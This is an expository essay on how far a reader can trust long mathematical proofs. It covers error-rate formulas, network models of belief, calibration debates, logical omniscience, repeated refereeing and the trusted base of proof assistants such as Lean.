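The modern version of the argument is about the length of proofs. In *Reasoning*, an essay of 1785 that Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2006, Reid says that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can't be more evident than its weakest link. When each link has its own chance of failing, the chain is usually less reliable than its weakest link. If a reader has a probability *p* of going wrong at each step and the errors are independent, the probability that she gets through *n* steps without one is

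(1 − p)^n

If each step of a proof independently has a probability p of being wrong, the probability that every step is correct falls as the proof gets longer. For p = 0.001, it falls to 50% at 693 steps. For p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 steps, 13% after 200 and less than 2% after 400. Even accomplished mathematicians make errors. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described himself as "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes".

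The result also depends on what counts as a step. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, counted 475 claims in the original text of Euclid's *Elements* and 174,597 in a version written in the proof assistant Coq. With *p* = 0.001, the formula gives a 62% chance of reading the original text without error and about one chance in 10^76 for the Coq version, though both contain the same mathematics. If a reader has a 0.001 chance of error on each of Euclid's claims, and each claim corresponds to nearly 400 Coq steps, her chance of error on a Coq step must be nearly 400 times lower. The formula is therefore not useful until someone has measured *p* for steps of a particular size.

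It also assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. A reader who misunderstands a definition is likely to go wrong wherever it appears. Suppose she makes an average of one mistake in every 1,000 steps. If her mistakes are independent, she completes a 1,000-step proof without any about 37% of the time. If they come ten at a time, she does so about 90% of the time, because the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer proofs. If we don't know how the errors are related, probability theory gives only wide limits. For 693 steps, each with a 0.001 chance of error, the chance of no error is at least 30.7%, if two errors never occur together, and at most 99.9%, if all the errors always occur together.

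The formula also assumes that the conclusion needs every step. Suppose instead that the author gives each of the 693 steps a second, independent justification that is just as likely to be wrong as the first. A step then fails only when both justifications are wrong, which has a probability of one in a million. Doubling the length of the proof in this way raises the probability that the whole argument holds to 99.93%.

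Finally, the formula treats every error as fatal, although authors can repair many of them. If only one error in a hundred is fatal, the 693-step proof has a 99.3% chance of containing no fatal error.

Long hand calculations come much closer to the formula's assumptions. Lucas's mistaken result about 2^89 − 1 came from a long series of numbers, each computed from the one before. A slip in any of them would normally spoil all the later ones, and the final result would not show where it was. The doubt that the formula predicts is therefore more justified for proofs that are mostly calculation than for proofs whose parts support each other.

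### Belief in a network of claims

Viteri and DeDeo wanted to explain how mathematicians come to believe long proofs despite the risk of error at each step. They distinguish between how a proof establishes its conclusion, which is purely by deduction, and how a reader becomes convinced that the proof is correct, which can also involve other kinds of reasoning.

Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo treat a proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it depends on. Readers who believe the premises become more confident in what follows from them, which is deductive reasoning. Readers can also reason abductively, becoming more confident in the premises because a consequence seems plausible. For example, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's proof that 1 + 1 = 2 did not settle any doubts about the sum, but getting the right answer gave readers more reason to trust the axioms.

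For the mathematics, Viteri and DeDeo borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up with each other. In the model's usual notation, t_i is +1 if the reader currently believes claim *i* and −1 if she does not. The probability of any overall pattern of belief is proportional to

exp(β Σ J_ij t_i t_j)

Here J_ij is non-zero only when claims *i* and *j* have a link, so patterns in which linked claims agree are more probable. The number β sets how strongly one claim influences another, and it corresponds to an error rate for a single step of

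ε = 1 / (1 + e^(2β))

At an error rate of 10%, each believed neighbour multiplies the odds that a claim is true by nine, and each disbelieved neighbour divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a claim with one believed neighbour is 90% likely to be true. With two the figure is nearly 99%, and with three it is about 99.9%. A claim with several links can therefore become more credible than any single step that supports it.

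The model is deliberately looser than logic. A deduction from two premises establishes its conclusion only if both are true, but in the model, belief in one premise raises belief in the conclusion even if the reader rejects the other.

In the simulations, the computer visits the claims one at a time and decides whether to change the reader's belief, based on the neighbouring claims and chance. A claim's degree of belief is the share of the time that the simulated reader accepts it. In the main runs, the reader starts out 75% inclined to accept each claim, and the computer continues until it has visited each claim about ten times on average.

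Viteri and DeDeo ran this on 48 proofs from Coq, including the Pythagorean theorem, the four colour theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They also used five works by human authors: Euclid's *Elements*, the *Conics* of Apollonius, Israel Herstein's textbook *Topics in Algebra*, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a 2015 paper in group theory by Sascha Orlik and Matthias Strauch. A Coq proof spells out every small inference, while a human author states only the main claims. Viteri and DeDeo reasoned that a reader works at a level of detail between the two, so a feature that both kinds of proof share probably holds for real reading too.

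As the error rate falls from 50%, belief in the final theorem jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty over a fairly narrow range. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. One claim's influence on another weakens with every step between them. But if the number of separate paths between the claims grows fast enough, the paths together make up for the weakening. Chains and simple tree-shaped proofs have too few paths for this jump to occur.

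Proofs have many paths because authors reuse results. A typical claim in the Coq proofs rests on about three others, but a few claims support hundreds of times as many others as the average claim does. At an error rate of 1% per step, belief in the final theorem was above 99% in 36 of the 48 Coq proofs, and above 99.9% in 21 of them. The table compares some of these results with those from the chain formula.

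| Proof | Claims in the network | Chance of no error in a chain of that length | Belief in the final theorem in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's *Elements*, original text | 475 | 0.8% | above 99.9% |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 24% | 94.1% |
| Orlik and Strauch | 61 | 54% | 95.1% |
| Four colour theorem, Coq | 12,407 | below 1 in 10^54 | 98.9% |
| Greatest common divisor algorithm, Coq | 10,792 | below 1 in 10^47 | 93.2% |

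The last two columns measure different things, since a reader can believe a theorem without having checked every step correctly. They show that, in the model, belief depends little on the length of a proof. The greatest common divisor algorithm has fewer claims than the four colour theorem but ends up with less confidence.

Several conditions can prevent near-certainty. In some proofs, such as that of Desargues's theorem, a few claims just below the conclusion have almost no other connections, so the rest of the network does little to support them. The network of Wiles's paper has unusually few connections, partly because he does not mention every common lemma each time he uses it. A reader who starts out only slightly more inclined to accept the claims than to reject them may also get stuck fully believing some parts of the network and fully disbelieving others.

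Too much confidence in one kind of reasoning can also lower a reader's belief in a theorem. For the four colour theorem, with an error rate of 10% for deductive links, her belief climbs past 90% as her trust in abductive links rises from nothing. It starts to fall when that trust reaches about 99%, and is back below 90% when the trust reaches 99.99%. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox. If a reader trusts her intuition about conclusions far more than her deductions, any doubt about the theorem spreads down through the proof, and the axioms have too little influence to stop it. If she trusts only deduction, a doubt about an early step undermines every step that depends on it.

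Most proofs also consist of modules, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. Modules limit the spread of doubt, so a reader can be convinced of one part of a proof before judging the others. This fits the distinction mathematicians draw between local errors, which an expert can repair, and global ones, which threaten the whole argument. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that global errors are most likely where two modules meet.

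The model describes how people come to believe proofs, but it cannot establish that they are right to. The formula for patterns of belief stays the same if every "true" becomes "false", so the network does not determine whether the reader ends up sure that the theorem is proved or sure that it is not. That depends mostly on the reader's initial inclination. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a flawed proof may have many plausible consequences and so convince mathematicians of something false. Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of flawed proofs to compare with the correct ones, so they could not test whether flawed proofs form recognisably different networks.

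Viteri and DeDeo's paper explains why mathematicians do not feel the doubt that the chain formula predicts. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that mathematicians who have absorbed a proof are describing what they see from a new vantage point, not multiplying the chances of a slip in each step. This does not settle whether what they see is accurate.

### How mathematicians make long proofs reliable

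In addressing this question, the logician Jeremy Avigad defends what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal proof is correct if, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal derivation. But a single wrong step invalidates a formal derivation, and a derivation of even a simple theorem can have thousands of steps. It is hard to see how a few pages of prose, read by a fallible person, could be good evidence that a derivation exists.

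Avigad answers that informal proofs do not work like long strings of symbols. Someone who has read a novel can reliably say what the main characters wanted, but not how many times the letter "p" appears. Mathematicians have developed ways of writing that make checking a proof more like the first task.

One way to limit doubt about a long proof is to divide it into lemmas, each with a clear statement. A reader can use a lemma without remembering its proof, so she has less to keep in mind. If the proof of a lemma turns out to be wrong, the author can often replace it without changing the rest. Lemmas can also be reused, which matters in Viteri and DeDeo's networks.

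A proof is also easier to check when it builds on familiar arguments. Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. The same is true, with small adjustments, of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The two proofs are nearly the same, and both use division with a remainder, so a reader who knows the first needs to check only the places where the Gaussian integers behave differently.

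Mathematicians also try to state claims so that mistakes are easy to find. They often prove a lemma in a more general form than they need, which gives readers more chances to find a counterexample. Suppose an author uses the rule that (ab)² = a²b² in an arbitrary group, a set with an operation that combines any two of its members. An experienced reader will test it on the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. If *a* and *b* are reflections in two different axes, doing either one twice changes nothing, so a²b² leaves the triangle as it was. But ab rotates the triangle by a third of a full turn, so (ab)² does not leave it as it was. The reader has found the error in a minute without checking any of the proof. The formula (1 − p)^n leaves out tests like this because it includes only the reader's chances of making a mistake, not her chances of noticing one.

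The last of these methods is to prove a result in more than one way. Authors often mention a second way to prove a step, and mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. They have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, so an error in one of them would now barely affect confidence in the theorem. In Hume's example, merchants' accounts were more reliable than the skill of a single accountant for the same reason.

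Avigad does not estimate how much these practices help. They reduce the risk of error without removing it, and they work best in fields with many known examples and several methods. In a new field, where all the examples come from the same few people and a result has only one proof, a long argument is closer to a chain of steps with nothing else to support it.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject the standard view. They accept that sound informal proofs can generally be turned into formal ones, but they attribute this to logicians having designed formal systems to capture the reasoning mathematicians already used. On their account, mathematicians' justification does not come from the existence of a formal derivation, and flawed proofs can be extremely valuable. If they are right, the number of steps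 in the formal derivation is an even weaker guide to how much doubt a reader should have. But the disagreement makes little difference to the risk of believing a false theorem, because both sides expect a good informal proof to survive formalization and accept that a reader may mistake a bad proof for a good one.

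## How high confidence in a theorem can reasonably go

The third premise of the argument from human error is that confidence in a theorem should not exceed what the checking and any other evidence support. The premise leaves open where this limit lies. Credences of 99% and 99.9999% both fall short of certainty, but the first leaves ten thousand times as much doubt as the second.

### One mistake in ten thousand

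In his essay *Infinite Certainty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, accepts that 2 + 2 is exactly 4 but asks how sure a person can be of it. He argues that someone who is 99.99% confident should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks this may be possible for 2 + 2 = 4, because it is extremely simple and everyone takes it for granted, but not for "53 is a prime number". He expects that someone who made 10,000 statements of that sort, using a new method each time, would be wrong more than once.

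A credence of 99.9999% would require making a million equally confident statements with about one error. At one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, that would take about a year. For one error in a trillion, Yudkowsky imagines talking for a hundred lifetimes, but at the same pace it would take about 950,000 years, or nearly 12,000 lifetimes of 80 years. The corrected figure strengthens his argument, and his mistake is an example of the problem he was describing.

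Peter de Blanc (2008), in a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*, supported the point with an online chat from 2006. He asked a friend, who had been awake since the day before, how likely it was that 81,241 is prime, and the friend answered "Very". The friend then gave 7 a probability of 1 of being prime and agreed to pay $100 if he ever found out that it was not. He accepted the same terms for 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, refused them for 27, 33, 39 and 49, and accepted them for 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47. After eight seconds, he also accepted them for 51, which is 3 × 17. He had declined to bet on 81,241, which is not prime either (it is 137 × 593).

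The friend got nothing in return for these promises, which is fair only to someone with a credence of 1. At a credence of 99.99%, each promise costs a cent on average.

A careful check that 53 is prime is much more reliable than the judgment in the chat, where a tired person went by how numbers looked. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so the only primes to try are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and dividing 53 by them leaves remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The same check on 51 quickly finds the factor 3.

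Critics of Yudkowsky's example also reject his test. If a well-calibrated person holds 10,000 statements at 99.99%, about one of them will be false, but someone can be 99.99% sure of one statement without being able to produce 9,999 others. She might run out of equally safe statements, or get careless and include worse ones. One critic who began such a list soon typed 1 + 0 = 10 when he meant 1 + 9 = 10. Such mistakes are a reason for less confidence in the later statements, not in the first. The critics are right, and 99.99% is a modest credence for the claim that 53 is prime, which people have checked many times.

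Still, it would be hard to confirm such a credence with a calibration test. A person who averages three mistakes per 10,000 statements has about a 5% chance of making none in a test of 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that her error rate is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 statements without a mistake. There are only 25 primes below 100, so the tester would have to include other kinds of statement, and the result would depend on which ones.

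For less familiar numbers, confidence depends more on the method of checking. One participant in the debate asked whether anyone could be 99.99% sure that 1159 is prime after seeing this stated in a single source. Another replied that three checks would be enough: a short computer program, a table of primes and a test by hand. If these fail one time in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. Any of the three would have shown that 1159 is 19 × 61. A third participant posted a program for recognising primes and expected to trust it with very high stakes after an hour spent proving it correct, but it classified 2 as composite.

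### What a credence of 1 would require

On a percentage scale, 99.99% looks very close to 100%. Odds give a better picture of the distance. A probability P corresponds to odds of P/(1 − P), so 90% is 9 to 1, 99.99% is 9,999 to 1, and 100% would be infinite. Evidence multiplies the odds. If an observation is five times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds on the claim fivefold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, and statisticians sometimes measure the result in decibels:

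log-odds = 10 × log₁₀(P/(1 − P))

The log-odds of a credence, measured in decibels, is 0 at 50%, about 20 at 99%, 40 at 99.99% and 60 at 99.9999%. Moving from 99% to 99.99% therefore takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 99%, and a credence of 100% is infinitely far up the scale.

If a checker passes every sound proof and one flawed proof in five, her approval multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by five, which adds about 7 decibels of evidence. Certainty would take infinitely many decibels, so no finite number of such approvals can provide it. A checker who never passed a flawed proof could provide it, but only to someone who was already certain that she was perfect.

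*Infinite Certainty* ends with a remark by Rafal Smigrodski, who did not like the idea of never being able to change his mind. A credence of 1 in a theorem is also a credence of 0 in its negation, and a probability of zero caused problems for a programmer who wrote software to find genes in bacterial DNA. The software multiplied together the probabilities of the short sequences in each candidate gene. Many possible sequences never occurred in the data he used to estimate these probabilities. When he gave these sequences a probability of zero, the software missed hundreds of genes in each genome, because a single zero cancelled all the other evidence for a gene. When he gave them a small positive probability instead, the software worked well, and making that probability a million times smaller hardly changed the results.

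### Logical truths in probability theory

The standard axioms of probability seem to require the credence that these arguments rule out. If A implies B, the axioms require B to be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible situation, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A person who follows the axioms must then be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated the digit. If the claim is false, she must be just as sure that it is false.

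Logical omniscience is the requirement that a rational person be certain of every theorem. Taken literally, it makes it irrational to be 95% sure of any theorem, even one that nobody has proved yet. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls this absurd, because not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds. Computers cannot meet the requirement either. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable method can assign probabilities consistent with a sufficiently rich theory.

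The usual defence of the probability axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if a particular theorem is true is bound to lose 40 cents. But, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker can set up such a bet against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. The loss shows that the seller lacks some mathematical knowledge, which is not the same as being irrational.

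The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the rule about implications should apply to a person only once she knows that the implication holds. On this view, a credence of 70% in Fermat's Last Theorem was allowed before Wiles proved it, but anyone who now knows that it is a theorem must give it probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the proposal gives no guidance on what credence to hold before a proof. It is also hard to apply after a proof appears, since a reader of Kempe's flawed argument in 1880 would have said she knew that the four colour theorem followed from the axioms.

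Garber wanted to explain how scientists can learn from evidence they already have. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by pointing out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Discovering that the theory implied the oddity raised his confidence, whereas a logically omniscient person would have known of the implication from the start.

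Garber's solution is to treat "A implies B" as a simple sentence that may be true or false, like "it rained on Tuesday". He adds a rule to make it behave like an implication:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

Anyone who is sure of A and sure that A implies B must also be sure of B. Credences can provably obey this rule and the probability axioms while nearly all sentences of the form "A implies B" have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The exceptions are those in which A is a tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not", and B is a contradiction.

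Suppose a mathematician is sure of the axioms of arithmetic, 60% sure that they imply a statement T, and 50% sure of T if they do not. Her credence in T is then 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If she learns that the axioms imply T, it rises to 1. What she usually learns, though, is that a referee found no mistake in a proof of T. If this makes her 99% sure of the implication, and tells her nothing else about T, her credence in T becomes

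0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995

Garber's system can represent doubt about a published proof, as long as the mathematician counts the referee's report, rather than the implication itself, as her evidence.

Gaifman, who saw nothing of philosophical interest in Mersenne's mistake, proposed in 2004 that the credences of a reasoner with limited powers of deduction need to respect only the logical relations the reasoner has the resources to work out. A theorem then gets probability 1 once the reasoner is able to prove it. In one of his examples, Jack studies 50 tosses of a coin and decides that they are random. Jill then tells him that a microchip controls the coin and gives him the formula, which correctly predicts the next 50 tosses. If Jack's initial credence in the formula was 0 because he had never imagined such a coin, the correct predictions cannot convince him.

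Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices, as de Finetti did with his dollar tickets. In their market, traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements while a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems, much as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database. The prices count as reasonable if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out efficiently could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each one once the theorem was proved. So the price of every theorem must approach a dollar in the long run.

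This condition also forces prices to reflect patterns nobody has proved. For distant digits of π that are too hard to compute, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces such prices but acknowledge that it is impractical.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' market model, the price of a theorem can be below a dollar at any given time, which represents uncertainty from not having had time to think. The model leaves out mistakes in proofs, because its deductive process never produces a false theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues also recommend avoiding extreme credences except in statements that someone has proved, but the argument from human error is about whether a statement that seems to have been proved really has been.

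### Repeated checking

The doubt that remains about a published proof depends on how often flawed proofs survive checking. Nobody has measured this, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 5% of proofs have a fatal flaw, each checker misses such a flaw 20% of the time, and no checker rejects a sound proof. The chance that a flawed proof gets past five independent checkers is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If a proof has passed all five, the probability that it is flawed is

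(0.05 × 0.00032) / (0.05 × 0.00032 + 0.95) ≈ 0.000017

or about 1.7 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 1% of fatal flaws are invisible to every checker, perhaps because everyone in the field shares the same mistaken assumption. Plemelj's false solution to Hilbert's 21st problem lasted 81 years, so this is not far-fetched. The other 99% of flaws still get past each checker 20% of the time. After five checks, the probability of a flaw is

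0.05 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032) / [0.05 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032) + 0.95] ≈ 0.00054

or about 5.4 in 10,000, which is 32 times as high. The table gives the number of flawed proofs in every 100,000 that have passed a given number of checks.

| Checks passed | If checkers can detect every flaw | If 1% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,042 | 1,083 |
| 2 | 210 | 260 |
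| 3 | 42 | 94 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 53 |

Invisible flaws make little difference to the first two checks, but after five checks nearly all the remaining risk comes from them. A sixth checker of the same kind would reduce the number only from 54 to 53. A different kind of check that caught half of the remaining flaws, visible and invisible alike, would reduce it to 27. This is a reason to look for a second proof instead of another referee, and to run a formal derivation through an independently written kernel.

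If the theorem has an 80% chance of being true even when its proof is flawed, the 54 in 100,000 chance of a flawed proof leaves about an 11 in 100,000 chance that the theorem is false, for a confidence of 99.989%. Under these assumptions, a theorem with five careful readers is about as certain as Yudkowsky thought "2 + 2 = 4" might be.

The limit on confidence depends almost entirely on the share of flaws that are invisible to checkers. If the share is 10% instead of 1%, the probability of a flaw after five checks is ten times higher, about 5 in 1,000. No one can learn this share by counting the flaws that checkers find, because that count leaves out the invisible ones. Another mathematician may later use the theorem and derive something absurd, as Granville and Soundararajan nearly did with the work of Goldston and Yildirim, but that can take decades.

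### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues show how this limit affects calculations meant to rule out disasters. In 1999 physicists studied whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create strange matter that would consume the Earth. They put the probability at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' estimate of the risk. Even if a flawed argument left only a one in a million chance of disaster, the possibility of a mistake would add 3 in a billion to the risk, which is more than the original estimate.

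Ord and colleagues consider an error rate of one in 1,000 reasonable for a single simple calculation. They base this partly on hospitals, where staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

The argument about the collider did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and calculated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. As with many flawed proofs, the conclusion still held after the gap was fixed.

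The same problem arises in pure mathematics. Computers often use the Miller–Rabin test to check whether a large number is prime. A composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round of the test, so its chance of passing 40 rounds is less than one in 10²⁴. But if the program has a one in a million chance of a fault that makes it pass every number, a composite number's chance of passing is about one in a million, and running more rounds doesn't reduce it.

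Some very small probabilities are not affected by doubts about the argument behind them. The organisers of a lottery may have fixed it, but according to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, there is no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else, so with ten million tickets his chance is still about one in ten million. A proof is different because a flaw in it can only make the theorem less likely to be true. Some people in an online debate about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, put the chance that it would destroy the universe at literally zero because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions all along. Their estimate assumed that this argument was correct.

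The chance of a flaw in an argument matters only when the calculated probability is extremely low. Ord and colleagues note that the chance of a flaw might change a 10% risk to 10.001%, which is a negligible difference. Similarly, an engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge faces a much greater risk from faulty steel than from an error in the proof.

### Whether the doubt defeats itself

A person can consistently be 99.9% confident that no belief deserves a credence of 1. Yudkowsky, who argues in an essay that nobody can be certain of anything, says that he is not absolutely sure of that either. Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself in a similar way. If there is a 90% chance that they were wrong to raise the catastrophe report's figure from one in a billion to one in a million, the other 10% still brings the overall probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times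 the report's figure. As with Hume's regress, doubting the doubt does not eliminate the original confidence or fully restore it.

A more serious objection is that probability theory depends on logic and arithmetic, so a person who doubts them cannot justifiably express that doubt as a probability. One reader of *Infinite Certainty* made this point about the principle that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Smigrodski thinks people can be less than certain of the mathematics behind Bayes' rule and still use it. An accountant can likewise use a calculator to work out how often calculators fail. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, no calculation would be reliable, so a credence of one in a billion in that possibility could not guide anyone's reasoning.

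Refusing to use a probability of 1 anywhere also conflicts with the axioms of probability. They require the probabilities of all the alternatives to add up to 1, so "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" has a probability of 1. Without this rule, mathematicians would have to rebuild much of the theory. Garber avoids this by treating probability theory as a hand-held calculator for a particular problem, in which tautologies have a probability of 1 but claims about what implies what need not. The 1 is then a simplification, and using it does not commit anyone to infinite confidence in real life.

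Some beliefs may still deserve a credence of 1. Readers of *Infinite Certainty* suggested "something exists" and "if A, then A". Others replied that people can make mistakes even while insisting that they cannot. This reply fails for "something exists", since a person has to exist to be mistaken about it. It is also hard to see how anyone could get "if A, then A" wrong without misunderstanding the sentence, and then the mistake would be about something else.

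Granting these exceptions barely weakens the argument from human error, which is about beliefs that depend on checking. To know that 53 is prime, a person has to do four divisions, or trust someone who has done them, and remember why four are enough. She can be far more than 99.99% sure that she got all this right, but people sometimes make mistakes in steps like these.

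## What a proof assistant checks and what it assumes

A proof assistant can take over the step-by-step part of checking, in which tired or hurried people slip, because a formal derivation is a calculation with symbols. O'Donnell (1999), in *The Sources of Certainty in Computation and Formal Systems*, gives a miniature example that writes whole numbers in binary and uses the sign ↑ for "add one". It has four rules:

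- Write any string of 0s, 1s and arrows twice, with an equals sign between the copies.
- Replace 0↑ with 1.
- Replace 1↑ with ↑0.
- Replace ↑ with 1 when it comes straight after the equals sign.

In binary, 3 + 1 = 4 is 11 + 1 = 100, and its derivation takes four lines:

```
11↑ = 11↑
11↑ = 1↑0
11↑ = ↑00
11↑ = 100
```

A checker only has to compare each line with the one above and find the rule that connects them. It needs no information about what the symbols stand for, so it cannot check whether these rules are a good description of adding one.

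### One theorem in Lean

The manual for Lean includes a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. With a name added, it reads:

```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The part between the colon and the sign `:=` is the statement. The rest is the proof script, the instructions for finding a proof. The only instruction here is `rfl`, short for reflexivity. It is a tactic, a program that tries to construct a proof, and it works when both sides of an equation compute to the same value.

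Lean first translates the statement into the more explicit language of its kernel, where "1" means a whole number rather than, for instance, a real number. The tactic then generates a full derivation in that language. For this theorem, the derivation is the single expression `Eq.refl 2`, which proves that 2 = 2.

The kernel ignores the script and examines only the derivation. In Lean's logic every expression has a type, so the type of 5 is "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel works out that `Eq.refl 2` has the type 2 = 2 and then has to decide whether this matches 1 + 1 = 2. If S(k) means the number after k, then 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)), and two equations define addition:

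m + 0 = m

m + S(k) = S(m + k)

So 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2. The two statements match, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the user had written 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would have compared 2 with 3 and rejected the theorem. For large numbers the kernel uses a faster built-in routine, so trusting a long calculation in Lean also means trusting that routine.

The online guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, explains that nobody has to trust the tactic. The tactic may contain bugs, or an AI system may have written the whole script, but the kernel rejects the derivation if a step is wrong. Similarly, anyone could check Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 by multiplying them, without trusting the method he used to find them.

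A Lean user who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean then fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The editor warns about the unfinished theorem, but a later theorem that relies on it still gets the two blue check marks that normally indicate success. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so the list will include `sorryAx` if any part of the proof is missing.

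The command matters because users can add their own axioms. An example in the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual adds a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel correctly accepts this derivation, because 2 = 5 does follow from that axiom.

### Keeping the derivation or discarding it

Lean stores the derivation after checking it, so a sceptic can write a separate checker and run it on the file. Proof assistants that allow this meet the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. The drawback is that the files can be large. The British computer scientist Robin Milner ran into this problem in 1972 with the proof checker Stanford LCF, on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte of memory.

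Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept theorems and threw away their derivations. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer erasing the early parts of a proof to make room on a small blackboard. To keep this safe, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. Programs can create theorems only from axioms and through a fixed set of operations, such as one that takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The programming language rejects any program that tries to turn an ordinary formula into a theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from this design. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the HOL Light kernel has fewer than 500 lines, so a person can read all of it.

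In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Paulson acknowledges that Milner's design has the weakness of leaving no certificate for an independent program to check. Paulson, who helped to develop LCF and Isabelle, still prefers it, and in *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025) he calls stored proofs "a huge waste of space". According to a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Coq users rarely look at the stored files, because they download each other's scripts and rerun them. That is a fair description of everyday use, but rerunning a script through the same kernel will repeat any mistake the kernel makes, so a stored derivation is valuable when someone suspects the kernel.

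Paulson also wants people to write proof scripts that a mathematician can read. Someone who does not trust computers can then follow the argument directly, and readers may notice a wrong definition because the proof takes an unexpected course.

### Pollack's two questions

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines that someone hands you computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To decide whether to believe this, he asks separately whether the files really contain a derivation in the stated formal system and whether the statement derived is really Fermat's Last Theorem.

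A machine can check whether the derivation is valid. Pollack advises anyone who doubts the machine to run the files through a simple checker that only verifies steps, and to read that checker's code. This works only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack repeats a remark by the computer scientist J Moore about his early prover, NQTHM. For years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

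No machine can tell whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, so a person has to read the statement, every definition it uses, the definitions behind those, and the list of axioms. That person can skip the lemmas and any definitions used only in the proof. For many theorems this reduces the reading from thousands of pages to a few lines. The reader also has to trust the software that displays those lines, because the checker works on an internal representation and the reader sees only a printed version of it.

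Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people must believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all, because it cannot gain credibility gradually as other proofs do. Pollack replies that it can, because different people can check the same derivation with different programs on different computers and compare the results. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the derivation is correct, but people still have to read the statement and agree on what it means.

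### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a machine-checked theorem to deserve belief. For Lean it has six parts:

1. The statement and its definitions must mean what readers take them to mean.
2. The axioms and rules of Lean's logic must not lead to a contradiction.
3. The kernel must apply those rules correctly.
4. The compiler, which turns the kernel's source code into a program that a computer can run, must not change what the code does.
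5. The hardware and operating system must run that program faithfully.
6. The person who reports the result must have done the check and must describe it accurately.

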